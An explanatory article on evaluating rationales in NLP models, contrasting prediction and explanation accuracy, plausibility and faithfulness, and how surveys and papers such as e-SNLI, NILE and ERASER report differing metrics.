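# Measuring explanation quality in NLP: why there is no standard metric, and how prediction accuracy and explanation accuracy come apart

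## What is a rationalizing model, and what can be measured about it?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Many NLP systems make predictions about text, such as whether a film review is favorable, whether a claim is true, or which of several answers fits a question. A rationalizing model also gives a reason for its prediction, called a rationale. Researchers want rationales because a neural network stores what it has learned in a huge number of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why it gave a particular answer, whereas a loan applicant or a physician can at least read a rationale.

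A rationalizing model produces two outputs that can be scored, the prediction and the rationale. The same metrics can apply to either, so a score such as "F1 = 0.62" means little unless the reader knows which output it describes.

### Two kinds of rationale

An extractive rationale consists of words or sentences selected from the input. A widely used example comes from *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), which uses reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. One reviewer gave a beer five stars for its look and four for its smell. The review also covers style, carbonation and aroma. The rationale for the look rating is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

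The system consists of two neural networks. A generator reads the whole review and marks each word as selected or not selected. An encoder then receives only the selected words and predicts the rating from them. Lei and colleagues trained the two together and never told the generator which words were the right ones. Training minimizes this cost:

cost = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

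Here x is the review, y is the true rating, and z is a string of ones and zeros that marks which words are selected. The first term is the squared error of the predicted rating. The λ₁ term penalizes each selected word, and the λ₂ term penalizes each switch between selected and unselected words, which favors unbroken phrases. The model thus learns its rationales by being trained to predict accurately from few words, and no term rewards it for picking the words a person would pick.

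A free-text rationale consists of newly written sentences. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers write reasons for the answers to multiple-choice questions. In one question, a man has been drinking and people cannot understand him. The reader must choose the cause from lower standards, slurred speech and falling down. The worker's reason was "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking." The researchers then trained a language model to write similar reasons and passed its output to a second model, which picked the answer.

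A free-text rationale can include knowledge that the input lacks. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets, gives the example of two contradictory sentences, one placing a dog on a race track and the other placing it in its yard. The written reason for the contradiction is that "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." No selection of words from the two sentences contains that fact. Extractive rationales are also called highlights, and free-text rationales are also called abstractive rationales or natural language explanations. The review adds a third type, structured explanations, such as chains of facts in a fixed format, which fall somewhere between the other two.

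Today's language models mostly explain their answers in free text, often through a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. The systems described in this section date from 2016 to 2021 and are far weaker. Their scores are outdated, but they are clear examples of what each score measures.

### Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and squared error

Accuracy is the share of items that are right. A model that labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly is 90% accurate. For rationales, somebody must first decide what counts as right. If the standard is whether judges accept a rationale, and they accept 80 of 100, the rationales are 80% accurate.

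Precision and recall compare the words a model selects with the words a person marked. Suppose a person marks 16 words of a review as the reason for its rating, and a model selects 10 words, 8 of which are among the 16. Precision is the share of the model's words that the person also marked, 8/10 or 0.80. Recall is the share of the person's words that the model also selected, 8/16 or 0.50. F1 combines them as 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / (0.80 + 0.50), which is about 0.62. F1 is closer to the lower of the two values, so a model cannot get a high F1 by selecting only one word the person is likely to have marked, or by selecting the entire review.

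Now suppose a collection contains 16 negative reviews. A classifier flags 10 reviews as negative and is right about 8 of them. Precision, recall and F1 are the same as before, although the calculation uses no rationales.

Mean squared error, where lower is better, suits predictions on a numeric scale. If two beers have true ratings of 1.0 and 0.4 and a model predicts 0.9 and 0.6, the errors are 0.1 and 0.2, their squares are 0.01 and 0.04, and the mean squared error is 0.025. The formula also works on rationales if both the model and people have scored the importance of every word.

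The beer experiments evaluated the predicted ratings by squared error and the selected words by precision. An encoder that read full reviews had a mean squared error of 0.0087 on ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, a typical error of about half a star out of five. The rationales for a beer's look had 96.3% precision, compared with 80.6% for a method that selected words by their attention weights.

That 96.3% needs some care. The answer key was a set of 994 reviews in which annotators had labeled each sentence with the aspect it covers. A selected word counted as correct if it stood in a sentence about the right aspect. In the ruby red-amber review, the words "from the look of it" belong to the same sentence as the color, so by this rule they would score perfectly, though they give nobody a reason for five stars. (The data have a further problem: Wiegreffe and Marasović left BeerAdvocate out of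 their review because it had been retracted.)

Later papers also scored the answer and the selected words separately. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, again scored ratings by squared error and selected words by precision. Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, reported accuracy for the answer in the same table as precision, recall and F1 for the selected words. A reader who quotes one number from such a table can easily attribute it to the wrong output.

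The risk is greater with free text, because the main reported figure may measure only the answers. Rajani and colleagues raised accuracy on their development questions from 63.8% to 72.6% by supplying generated reasons. Both percentages count correct answers, so a right answer would count in full even if the reason given for it were absurd.

Researchers sometimes use the quality of a model's answers to judge its rationales. In a second experiment, Lei and colleagues extracted short fragments from questions on a technical help forum and measured how well a search system found similar questions from the fragments alone. They used mean average precision, which is higher when relevant items appear nearer the top of a ranking. The best fragments scored 55.6 on the test set, compared with 53.0 for the full question bodies and 60.0 for the titles. Lei and colleagues explicitly assumed that better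 rationales should give better retrieval. If that assumption is wrong, the score measures little beyond the search system's performance.

### Plausible, faithful, useful

A rationale can be good in different ways. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, or how closely it matches the rationale they would give. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's prediction. A rationale may also help an observer catch more of the model's mistakes or better predict its output (simulatability).

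Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers must evaluate faithfulness separately from plausibility, and that many papers conflated the two or didn't specify which one was being measured. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because the judge relies on it in a decision with legal consequences.

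They drew strict rules from this. People should not rate faithfulness, because anyone who could see how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. Faithfulness should also not be judged against human reference rationales, which people mark or write as an answer key. These record why a person thinks the correct answer is correct, but a faithful rationale has to show how the model reached its answer, even if the answer is wrong and the rationale looks odd beside the key. This second argument seems stronger. The argument about raters has an exception, because a researcher who deliberately builds a model to follow a known rule does know the true reason for its predictions.

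An explanation that helps users is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model made its predictions.

Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, give a measured example of a rationale that is plausible but unfaithful. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained three text generators, one per label, so that every pair of sentences came with three candidate explanations, each supporting a different label. In the full NILE system, another network uses both the sentences and the candidates to pick a label. In a "post-hoc"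 version, a classifier picks a label from the two sentences alone and the system then displays the candidate written for that label, so the displayed text has no influence on the prediction. Another version, NILE-NS, receives the candidates but omits the training step in which the network learns to score an example's own explanation above one borrowed from another example.

Five annotators judged the explanations for the first 100 test items. In a separate test, the researchers replaced each explanation with a random one for the same label and checked whether the predictions stayed the same. For NILE and NILE-NS, the table shows results for the Aggregate variant.

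| System | Correct labels out of 100 | Correct explanations out of 100 | Label accuracy before and after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post-hoc | 90 | 81.4 | does not apply |
| NILE-NS | 89 | 80.6 | 91.6% → 89.6% |
| NILE | 90 | 81.4 | 91.2% → 31.6% |

The annotators rated the three systems about equally, since a one-point gap on 100 items is not meaningful. But the systems work very differently. NILE's accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing among three labels when its explanations were swapped for ones that didn't fit the sentences. NILE-NS's accuracy barely changed, presumably because, as Kumar and Talukdar suggest, it used the typical form of an explanation and ignored the content. They had designed NILE to pass this test, and they concede that it may have learned other shortcuts. The swap shows that NILE's predictions depend on its explanations, but not that the explanations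 describe how it decides.

A rationale can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose nearly all the negative film reviews in the training data happen to end in three dots, and a classifier learns to go by the dots. A rationale consisting of the dots would be faithful, but no reader would accept it as a reason to dislike a film.

Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *From outputs to insights*, describe a "degeneration problem" in systems that train a selecting network and a predicting network together. One network overfits to noise from the other, and the rationales become nonsensical. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) includes an example from the beer-review model. The predicting network receives only the nonsensical words, so the rationale is faithful to that half of the system. But it doesn't show why the selecting network, which received the whole review,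 chose those words.

### Four meanings of "explanation accuracy"

Authors have used "explanation accuracy", or a similar phrase, for quite different things, although it sounds like the natural counterpart of prediction accuracy. Lei and colleagues used "extraction accuracy of 96%" for the precision figure above, the share of selected words that fell in sentences on the right topic.

In *Rationalization for explainable NLP*, Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) surveyed 33 papers and found no standard evaluation in use. They objected that scoring the prediction is insufficient because "the accuracy of the NLE [natural language explanation] also needs to be considered", and gave the example of an accurate prediction with an unclear and incomprehensible explanation. That example concerns clarity, but a clear explanation can still be false. They then discuss BLEU and ROUGE, which compare generated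 text with reference texts, often written by people, essentially by matching words. Neither measure directly tests whether an explanation is clear or true.

Kumar and Talukdar measure explanation accuracy more exactly, using yes-or-no judgments of correctness from five people without NLP expertise. The result still depends on how the judgments are counted. For the post-hoc system, the average annotator accepted 81.4 of 100 explanations, but all five accepted only 68. As shares of the 90 correctly labeled items, those figures are 90.4% and 75.6%. The paper reports all four numbers and treats faithfulness as something to evaluate separately.

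The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "explanation accuracy" in almost the opposite sense. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021, NIST IR 8312) uses the term for the requirement that an explanation correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. The report distinguishes this from decision accuracy, which concerns whether the system's judgment is correct. Whether the intended audience can understand the explanation falls under a separate principle, "meaningful". NIST's explanation accuracy is therefore close to faithfulness, which the NILE paper excludes from the term.

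A system can meet one definition and fail the other. The post-hoc version of NILE scores 81.4 with the annotators but would fail NIST's requirement, because the displayed text played no part in the decision. The film classifier that reports its three dots would satisfy NIST's requirement, but the annotators would give it no credit.

NIST's definition of explanation accuracy also leaves open how to measure it. Phillips and colleagues allow the standard to vary with the audience, since a short explanation for a layperson must leave out detail that an expert would need. They noted in 2021 that decision accuracy had established metrics, while researchers were still developing metrics for explanation accuracy. One existing method they list is to have people evaluate the explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg had ruled out a year earlier as a test of faithfulness.

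## Why do papers report such different metrics?

Gurrapu and colleagues surveyed papers from 2007 to early 2022 and found no standard evaluation in use. They list examples of what researchers used instead: mean squared error, accuracy, F1, precision and analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether several groups differ by more than chance would explain. They cite eight papers for these five statistics and name accuracy as the most popular.

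In five of the eight papers, the listed statistic measures only the model's answers rather than any rationale, and two of those five papers describe models that produce no rationale.

### Three metrics in one paper

Lei and colleagues are listed for mean squared error. Their lowest error, 0.0087, comes from a preliminary test of the encoder alone. The encoder beat an older type of classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), which had an error of 0.0100 even with six times as much data. This result doesn't measure the quality of the rationales, because the generator had not selected any words.

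Squared error becomes relevant to rationales only in the researchers' next experiment, where the encoder saw just the words the generator had picked. They plotted the error against the share of text selected, which a length penalty controls. Even with few words selected, the error was close to that of the best full-text encoder. The selected words therefore held most of the information the encoder needed, though a person might still not find them a convincing reason for the prediction.

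Lei and colleagues reported the precision of the selected words, which was 96.3% on look, 95.1% on smell and 80.2% on palate. They didn't report recall, which is reasonable here because the answer key marks whole sentences and the model is supposed to pick short phrases. For smell, it selected 7% of a review, or about ten words. But precision alone favors systems that select little text, so they compared systems with roughly equal amounts of text selected.

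The precision figures also depend on the training data. Drinkers who like how a beer looks tend to like how it smells, and ratings for different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%. A model could therefore predict the rating for look from words about smell. Lei and colleagues trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews chosen to weaken this correlation. Plyler, Green and Chi (2022), in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, rebuilt the method with newer networks. For look, precision was 86.9% after training on the decorrelated reviews and 56.3% after training on reviews with the natural correlations. Correlation may not account for the whole gap, because the two training sets may differ in other ways and results varied a lot between runs (the lower figure has a standard deviation of 17 points). Still, precision differed by 30 points with the same metric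 and method, so comparing precision figures across papers can be misleading.

The help-forum experiment used a different metric, mean average precision. Precision could not be computed because nobody had marked the important words in the forum's questions. But annotators had judged which of 20 candidate questions were similar to each query, and those judgments could be used to score a search system's ranking. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each rank where a relevant question appears. If a query has two relevant questions and the system puts them first and fourth, average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. Mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all queries.

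By this measure, selecting more text did not always help. One version of the generator scored 53.6 on the test questions when it kept 9.7% of the words and 52.6 when it kept 19.7%. The best rationales matched the titles on the development questions, at 56.5, but scored 4.4 points below them on the test questions. Because results shifted this much between question sets, differences of about a point between systems probably mean little.

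Lei and colleagues used the same basic method in both experiments. They changed metrics because one dataset came with ratings and labeled sentences, and the other came with similarity judgments.

### What the other papers scored

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted a classifier that could learn from fewer examples. One of them went through 1,800 movie reviews and highlighted the phrases that justified each label. For every highlighted phrase, the researchers made a copy of the review without it, and they trained an SVM to be less sure about the copy than about the original. For a positive review, the added condition is

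w·x − w·v ≥ μ

where x is the original review, v is the copy, w is the set of weights the classifier learns, and μ is the required gap. (The full version lets the classifier break the condition at a cost.) Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removes about a third of the errors. Both percentages count correctly labeled reviews. The trained classifier outputs "positive" or "negative" and no reason, so there is no rationale to score.

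Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan (2018) also use F1 to score predicted truth ratings in *Where is your Evidence*. They used 12,836 short political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-level scale from "true" to "pants on fire". From the article about each statement, they extracted the sentences that explain the rating, removed the rating itself, and gave the remaining text to a classifier along with the statement. Adding this text raised the test-set F1 of a simple classifier (logistic regression) from 0.25 to 0.37. This F1 does not measure explanation quality, because the classifier reads the fact-checkers' explanations and does not write its own.

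Rajani and colleagues generated rationales and reported answer accuracy along with three measures that the survey's list omits, including perplexity and BLEU. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next word. Their value of 32 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. BLEU measures word matches on a scale that runs to 100, and the generated explanations scored only 4.1 against the ones that crowd workers had written.

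One of the paper's examples suggests that such a low BLEU score doesn't necessarily mean the explanations are bad. The question is where a man packing for a long hike put the food. The worker's explanation was "Backpacks are used on hikes", and the model's was "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies". The two share no words, although the model's is arguably the better reason.

For the third measure, people guessed the answer from an explanation and the answer choices, without seeing the question. Their guesses matched the model's answer 42% of the time with generated explanations and the human answer 52% of the time with worker-written ones, so the generated explanations were only moderately worse by this test.

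Accuracy is an unreliable measure of the quality of these explanations. On a newer version of the questions, with five answer choices instead of three, the system with generated explanations scored 55.7%, slightly below the 56.7% of a model without them. Rajani and colleagues checked the explanations that accompanied wrong answers and found no obvious problems. Many contained the correct answer, but the model that chose the answer had failed to use it.

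With Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization*, the survey picked the less informative number. They trained classifiers on movie and beer reviews and penalized them for relying on words outside the phrases that people had marked. To find out which words a classifier relied on, they deleted phrases or sentences and recorded how much the prediction changed. They then compared these importance scores with the human markings, using a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are:

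½ [KL(s‖r) + KL(r‖s)]

Here s is the model's importance scores and r is the human markings, each rescaled to add up to 1. The divergence, which Du and colleagues called credibility, is zero when s and r agree perfectly and has no upper limit. For one type of network on the movie reviews, the extra training reduced the divergence from 2.86 to 2.24, while accuracy went from 93.7% to 93.8%. Accuracy alone, the statistic in the survey's list, would not show this improvement.

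*RerrFact* (2022) describes a system that checks scientific claims in stages. It retrieves relevant abstracts, selects sentences as the rationale, and predicts whether they support or refute the claim. The paper uses F1 to evaluate both the rationale and the answer. The answer has two F1 scores, 87.14% for filtering out unrelated evidence and 82.67% for telling support from refutation.

Plyler and colleagues report the only listed statistic that scores just the rationale, which is its precision against human annotations. They also report answer accuracy, but they measure it on the development set, whereas precision comes from a separate annotated set, which for hotels contains 198 reviews. Their system always selects 10% of the text, so if annotators marked only 5% of a review, even the best possible selection would have a precision of 50%. A low score could therefore partly reflect short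 human markings.

The remaining paper, by Das and Chernova (2020), is about chess. According to Gurrapu and colleagues, the researchers generated rationales from a chess program that plays better than its users, then ran a user study against two baselines to see whether the rationales improved people's play. ANOVA compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. It yields an F statistic, which is unrelated to F1, and a p-value, the probability of differences at least this large if the rationales had no effect. Neither measures quality, and with enough participants even a trivial improvement gives a low p-value. The evidence for or against the rationales is how well people played, and ANOVA only helps to judge whether a difference in their play is real.

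| Paper | Statistic in the survey's list | What it scored | Rationale the system outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lei and colleagues | Mean squared error | Answer | Selected words |
| Zaidan and colleagues | Accuracy | Answer | None |
| Rajani and colleagues | Accuracy | Answer | Written explanation |
| Du and colleagues | Accuracy | Answer | Importance scores |
| Alhindi and colleagues | F1 | Answer | None |
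| *RerrFact* | F1 | Answer and rationale | Selected sentences |
| Das and Chernova | ANOVA | Human performance | Reasons for chess moves |
| Plyler and colleagues | Precision | Rationale | Selected words |

So the survey's list exaggerates the disagreement over how to score answers and hides the real one, over how to measure rationales. Squared error, accuracy and F1 differ because they score different kinds of answers. For rationales, Lei, Rajani, Du and their colleagues used six measures between them (precision, retrieval, perplexity, BLEU, people's guesses and KL divergence), and the list includes none of the six for their papers.

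### An almost empty column

Gurrapu and colleagues also listed all 33 papers in tables with a column headed "XAI Metric" (XAI stands for explainable AI). They filled in four of the 33 cells. Two of the four name methods for producing explanations instead of measures of their quality. One contains "Attention Score", and the other contains LIME and Integrated Gradients, which estimate how much each input word contributed to a prediction.

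That leaves two actual measures. Sufficiency is how well a model keeps its prediction when given only the rationale, and comprehensiveness is how far its confidence falls when the rationale is deleted from the input.

The survey's explanation-metric column is blank for 31 of 33 papers, but this doesn't show that those papers never evaluated their explanations. The blank cells include those for Lei, Rajani and Du, and the one for Kumar and Talukdar, who had five people judge NILE's explanations. The cell for UNIREX lists only comprehensiveness, though the survey's own summary of that paper also includes sufficiency and three measures of agreement with human reference rationales. The blanks may have more to do with the unclear category than with the papers, since even people who had reviewed the whole literature had no settled idea of what to enter as an explanation metric.

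Gurrapu and colleagues found human-centered evaluation in 15 of the 33 papers, mostly with crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. It was most common in papers on commonsense reasoning (three of four) and papers that covered several domains (four of six). Two of the five reading comprehension papers used it, as did six of the other 18 papers.

These 15 papers don't share a metric either. Participants guessed answers in Rajani's study and played chess in Das and Chernova's. Liu and colleagues (2019) generated explanations for ratings in product and airline reviews and compared their system with a basic version. Their system's explanations were better or equally good for 57.62% of the items. If a fifth of the items were ties, its explanations would have been better for about 38% and worse for about 42%.

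### Where the differences come from

Papers report different metrics partly because their rationales take different forms. When a rationale consists of selected words, researchers can check them against a marked text and calculate precision, recall and F1. A newly written sentence has no fixed units to check, so they use BLEU, perplexity or human judges. The survey classes 27 of its 33 papers as extractive and six as abstractive, though a few of the labels look doubtful. For example, it classes a 2017 system that writes out solutions to algebra problems as extractive, even though its creators evaluated it with perplexity and BLEU, the usual measures for written text.

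Answer keys matter at least as much. Marking rationales is slow. When Zaidan and colleagues timed four annotators, three took roughly twice as long to label a review if they also highlighted the reasons, and the fourth took more than four times as long. Few datasets have such markings, and researchers reuse the ones that exist. Du and colleagues, for example, measured credibility with the 2007 movie-review highlights, which Zaidan and colleagues had collected to train more accurate classifiers. The keys also differ in what they mark. Zaidan's annotators highlighted persuasive phrases, whereas the beer-review key used by Lei and colleagues labels whole sentences by topic. A precision of 80% is much harder to reach with phrase highlights than with sentence labels.

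Papers also report different metrics because they have different purposes. Zaidan et al. and Alhindi et al. used human reasons to get better labels, so they were right to report accuracy and F1. Das and Chernova wanted to improve people's play, so they measured people's performance. Plyler et al. wanted a model to find the passages that people would point to, which precision against human markings tests directly. Each metric suits its purpose, but they measure different things, and a survey that lists the results in one sentence makes it easy to compare them by mistake.

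Some further variety comes from each task's conventions and has nothing to do with explanation. Beer ratings are numbers, so squared error suits them. PolitiFact's categories differ in size, with 267 test statements rated half true and 92 rated pants on fire. A single accuracy figure could hide poor results on the rare categories, so researchers often prefer F1. Gurrapu and colleagues accept that metrics should depend on the task.

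### The same spread in 2025

All of these papers predate today's language models, but the metrics still vary. In *Explainability in Practice*, Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues (2025) reviewed explainable NLP in seven areas, including medicine, finance and hiring. They covered more than rationalizing models, and the numbers they report are also more varied. As evidence that explainability works, they cite 92% accuracy at detecting which aspects of a product reviewers mention, an F1 of 94% for the sentiment of tweets, and a chatbot study in which usability explained 59% of the variation in users' trust. They concede that such figures mostly measure task performance and "indicate feasibility, not comparability". They also found that studies in hiring and customer relations rarely test whether explanations are faithful.

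The two surveys even disagree about what individual papers measured. Both include ERASER, a benchmark for extractive rationales, as well as UNIREX and a 2021 paper by Fomicheva and colleagues, who used explanations of translation-quality scores to locate translation errors. The tables list these metrics:

| Work | Gurrapu and colleagues | Mohammadi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERASER | Sufficiency | Fidelity, comprehensiveness |
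| UNIREX | Comprehensiveness | Precision, recall, F1 |
| Fomicheva and colleagues | LIME, Integrated Gradients | Pearson and Kendall correlations |

No entry matches between the 2023 and 2025 surveys. The 2025 column is headed only "Metrics", which may explain some of the difference, but for ERASER both surveys list measures of explanations, and the measures are different. Plyler and colleagues' work, the 2023 survey's only example of precision, has no metric in the 2025 table.

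Papers also differ on what BLEU measures. Gurrapu and colleagues discussed it in connection with explanation accuracy, while Mohammadi and colleagues list it under coherence, meaning that an explanation is logically consistent and readable. They warn that a coherent explanation can misrepresent what the model did. Yet the sentence about storing food in a backpack would get a BLEU score of zero against the worker's version, even though it is perfectly readable.

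Since the earlier survey, researchers have begun to build benchmarks that apply many metrics to the same explanations. Mohammadi and colleagues report that these metrics often disagree, so the choice of metric can determine which explanation method appears best.

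## Can a model predict well and explain badly?

A model can predict well and explain badly. In *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), a network labelled 84% of test items correctly, but only about a third of its explanations for the correctly labelled items were right. The network is long obsolete, but the study is still worth knowing in detail because the researchers graded explanations by hand and ran a control experiment that shows how a model can get labels right for bad reasons. Studies from 2025 and 2026 also found right answers with bad reasoning in much stronger models.

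### The e-SNLI task and its grading

The task is natural language inference, as in the NILE study. Each example is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, labeled as entailment (the premise implies the hypothesis), contradiction or neutral. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has about 570,000 such pairs, and Camburu and colleagues paid crowd workers to write reasons for the labels. In one pair, the premise describes an adult holding a stick and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The worker explained the contradiction by writing, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

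To evaluate their networks, the researchers read the explanations for the first 100 test items and scored each from 0 to 1. For neutral and contradictory pairs, one valid reason earned full marks. For entailment pairs, an explanation had to justify everything the hypothesis adds to the premise, so it scored k/n if it gave k of the n reasons needed. For example, one premise describes three young men in hoods standing in a street and facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that three people in hoods pose for a picture. The explanation "three young men are people" scored 0.33.

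Human explanations also fall short of a perfect score under these rules. In a sample of 1,000 explanations from the crowd workers, the error rate was 9.6% overall and almost 20% for entailment, often because workers gave only one of several reasons. A realistic ceiling for scores is therefore about 90%.

### Right labels from half the input

The people who wrote the SNLI hypotheses tended to use certain words for each label. "Friends" and "old" appear very often in neutral hypotheses, "animal" and "outdoors" mostly in entailments, and "nobody" and "sleeping" mostly in contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues found that a network could label 67% of the test pairs correctly without seeing the premise.

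Camburu and colleagues tested whether a network could write explanations from the hypothesis alone as easily as it could predict labels. They trained a separate network for each task. On the first 100 test items, the first network got 66 labels right, about twice what guessing among three labels would achieve. The second network's explanations scored 6.83 points out of 100.

A network given only the hypothesis can't determine how the two sentences are related, so most of those 66 labels must come from shortcuts such as the word habits above. A network given both sentences can use the same shortcuts, and its accuracy doesn't show whether it does. Explanations are harder to produce from shortcuts because a valid reason usually has to mention something in the premise. For example, the word "nobody" suggests a contradiction but doesn't indicate what the hypothesis contradicts.

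The researchers concluded that shortcuts are about ten times less useful for explanations than for labels. That ratio is a bit unfair, since a random label is right a third of the time and a random sentence almost never is. It may be better to ask how much each output suffers when the premise is missing. The main network in the study, which read both sentences, got 80 of the same 100 labels right and earned about 28 points for its explanations. Without the premise, the number of correct labels was 18% lower and the explanation score was 75% lower. (The networks also differed in size and training, so this comparison is rough.)

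### The networks that read both sentences

The main network turns the two sentences into a list of numbers. A classifier predicts the label from these numbers, and a text generator writes an explanation from the same numbers and the predicted label. The researchers chose the model's settings for label accuracy alone.

They also tried the reverse order, in which one network writes an explanation and a second network predicts the label from that explanation without access to the original sentences. In one version, an attention mechanism lets the first network look back at individual words while it writes.

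| Network | Label accuracy (full test set) | Correct explanations among correctly labelled items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 84.01% | does not apply |
| Predict, then explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.59% | 49.80% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Of the three networks that generate explanations for their predictions, the one with the most accurate labels produced the worst explanations. The researchers also trained and selected the networks for different objectives, so this result doesn't show a trade-off between accuracy and explanation quality.

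The explanation scores are based on roughly 80 items per network, so chance alone could move each score by up to about ten points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 35% and 64%, but it might explain the one between 50% and 64%. In the doctoral thesis that includes this work, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) also describes grading the explanations without a second rater.

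In one pair, the premise describes a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis describes a man eating a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. All three networks correctly answered "contradiction", but two of their explanations scored 0. One was "One can not be looking and eating simultaneously", which is false, and the other said that nobody can look at "a medical and a book" at the same time. The third network wrote "A man is not a woman" and got full marks, which may be generous because the premise doesn't give the assistant's sex.

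Label accuracy and explanation accuracy differed even more on unfamiliar data. The researchers tested the predict-then-explain network, without retraining, on two other inference datasets. On SICK-E, it labelled 53.54% of items correctly, and 30.64% of its explanations for correctly labelled items were right. On MultiNLI, which covers many kinds of written and spoken English, label accuracy was slightly higher at 57.16%, but only 1.92% of such explanations were right. That is about one correct explanation, since the researchers again graded only the first 100 items. The wrong explanations on SICK-E were mostly on topic, while those on MultiNLI were generally nonsense.

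### Selected words that people would not select

Extractive rationales can fail in the same way. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) collected seven datasets with rationales marked by people, and tested several systems that predict only from text they have selected. One was Lei and colleagues' generator-and-encoder design, rebuilt with newer networks and trained once on the task labels alone and once on human rationales as well. Another was a pipeline whose two parts learn separately, the first to select what people marked and the second to predict from it.

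The table shows three of the datasets. CoS-E uses the commonsense questions from Rajani and colleagues, here with highlighted words as rationales. The task score is accuracy for CoS-E and F1 for the other two. Span overlap counts a selected passage only if it closely matches a marked one, while word overlap compares individual words.

| Dataset | System | Task score | Span overlap | Word overlap |
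| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movie reviews | Lei design, labels only | 0.920 | 0.012 | 0.322 |
| Movie reviews | Lei design, with human rationales | 0.914 | 0.124 | 0.285 |
| Movie reviews | Pipeline | 0.860 | 0.075 | 0.145 |
| e-SNLI | Lei design, labels only | 0.903 | 0.261 | 0.379 |
| e-SNLI | Lei design, with human rationales | 0.917 | 0.693 | 0.692 |
| e-SNLI | Pipeline | 0.733 | 0.704 | 0.701 |
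| CoS-E | Lei design, labels only | 0.476 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CoS-E | Lei design, with human rationales | 0.477 | 0.255 | 0.331 |
| CoS-E | Pipeline | 0.344 | 0.389 | 0.519 |

Of the three systems tested on movie reviews, the one with the best task score also has the best word overlap with the human rationales, but almost no span overlap. It probably picks scattered words from the marked passages and rarely a whole phrase. So whether it explains badly depends on which overlap score is used.

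On e-SNLI and CoS-E, the best predictor has worse rationales than the pipeline. The difference in overlap is substantial on CoS-E, but on e-SNLI it is about 0.01, which is too small to matter.

Nobody could tell from the task scores which of the two versions of the Lei design had learned to select sensible evidence. On CoS-E, the version trained on labels alone had zero word overlap, yet its accuracy was 0.476, compared with 0.477 for the other version. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the version trained on labels alone had a task score of 0.718 and a word overlap of 0.000, while the other had 0.719 and 0.234.

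Good predictions and human-like rationales often go together. On FEVER, the pipeline had the highest task score (0.877) and the highest word overlap (0.812). It also led on both measures on two other datasets.

Low overlap with human annotations doesn't prove that a rationale is unfaithful. DeYoung and colleagues regard all of these systems as "inherently faithful" because the part that makes the prediction receives only the selected words. A long film review may contain a dozen phrases that would each justify the rating, so a system can rely on phrases the annotators skipped and still give a faithful rationale. The score of 0.012 shows only that the system rarely selects the passages people would mark.

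A correct free-text explanation may still be unfaithful. Camburu points out that the text generator in the predict-then-explain network has no access to the classifier's inner workings. Even the 34.68% of explanations that are correct may therefore not describe how the classifier chose the label.

### Scoring only the correctly answered items

The e-SNLI percentages leave out items the model labeled incorrectly, which seems sensible because a model that predicts the wrong label will not write a correct argument for the right one. But each model is then graded on a different set of items, and a model that labels more hard items correctly can look worse as a result.

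Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. Model A gets only the 60 easy ones right and explains 48 of those well, so its explanation score is 48/60, or 80%. Model B has the same results on the easy questions, but it also answers 30 hard ones correctly and explains 15 of those well, so its score is 63/90, or 70%. Model B scores lower even though it matches Model A on the easy questions and does better on the hard ones.

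There are two obvious ways to fix the comparison. If only the 60 shared questions count, both models score 80%. B scores higher, 63% to 48%, if every wrong answer counts as a failed explanation.

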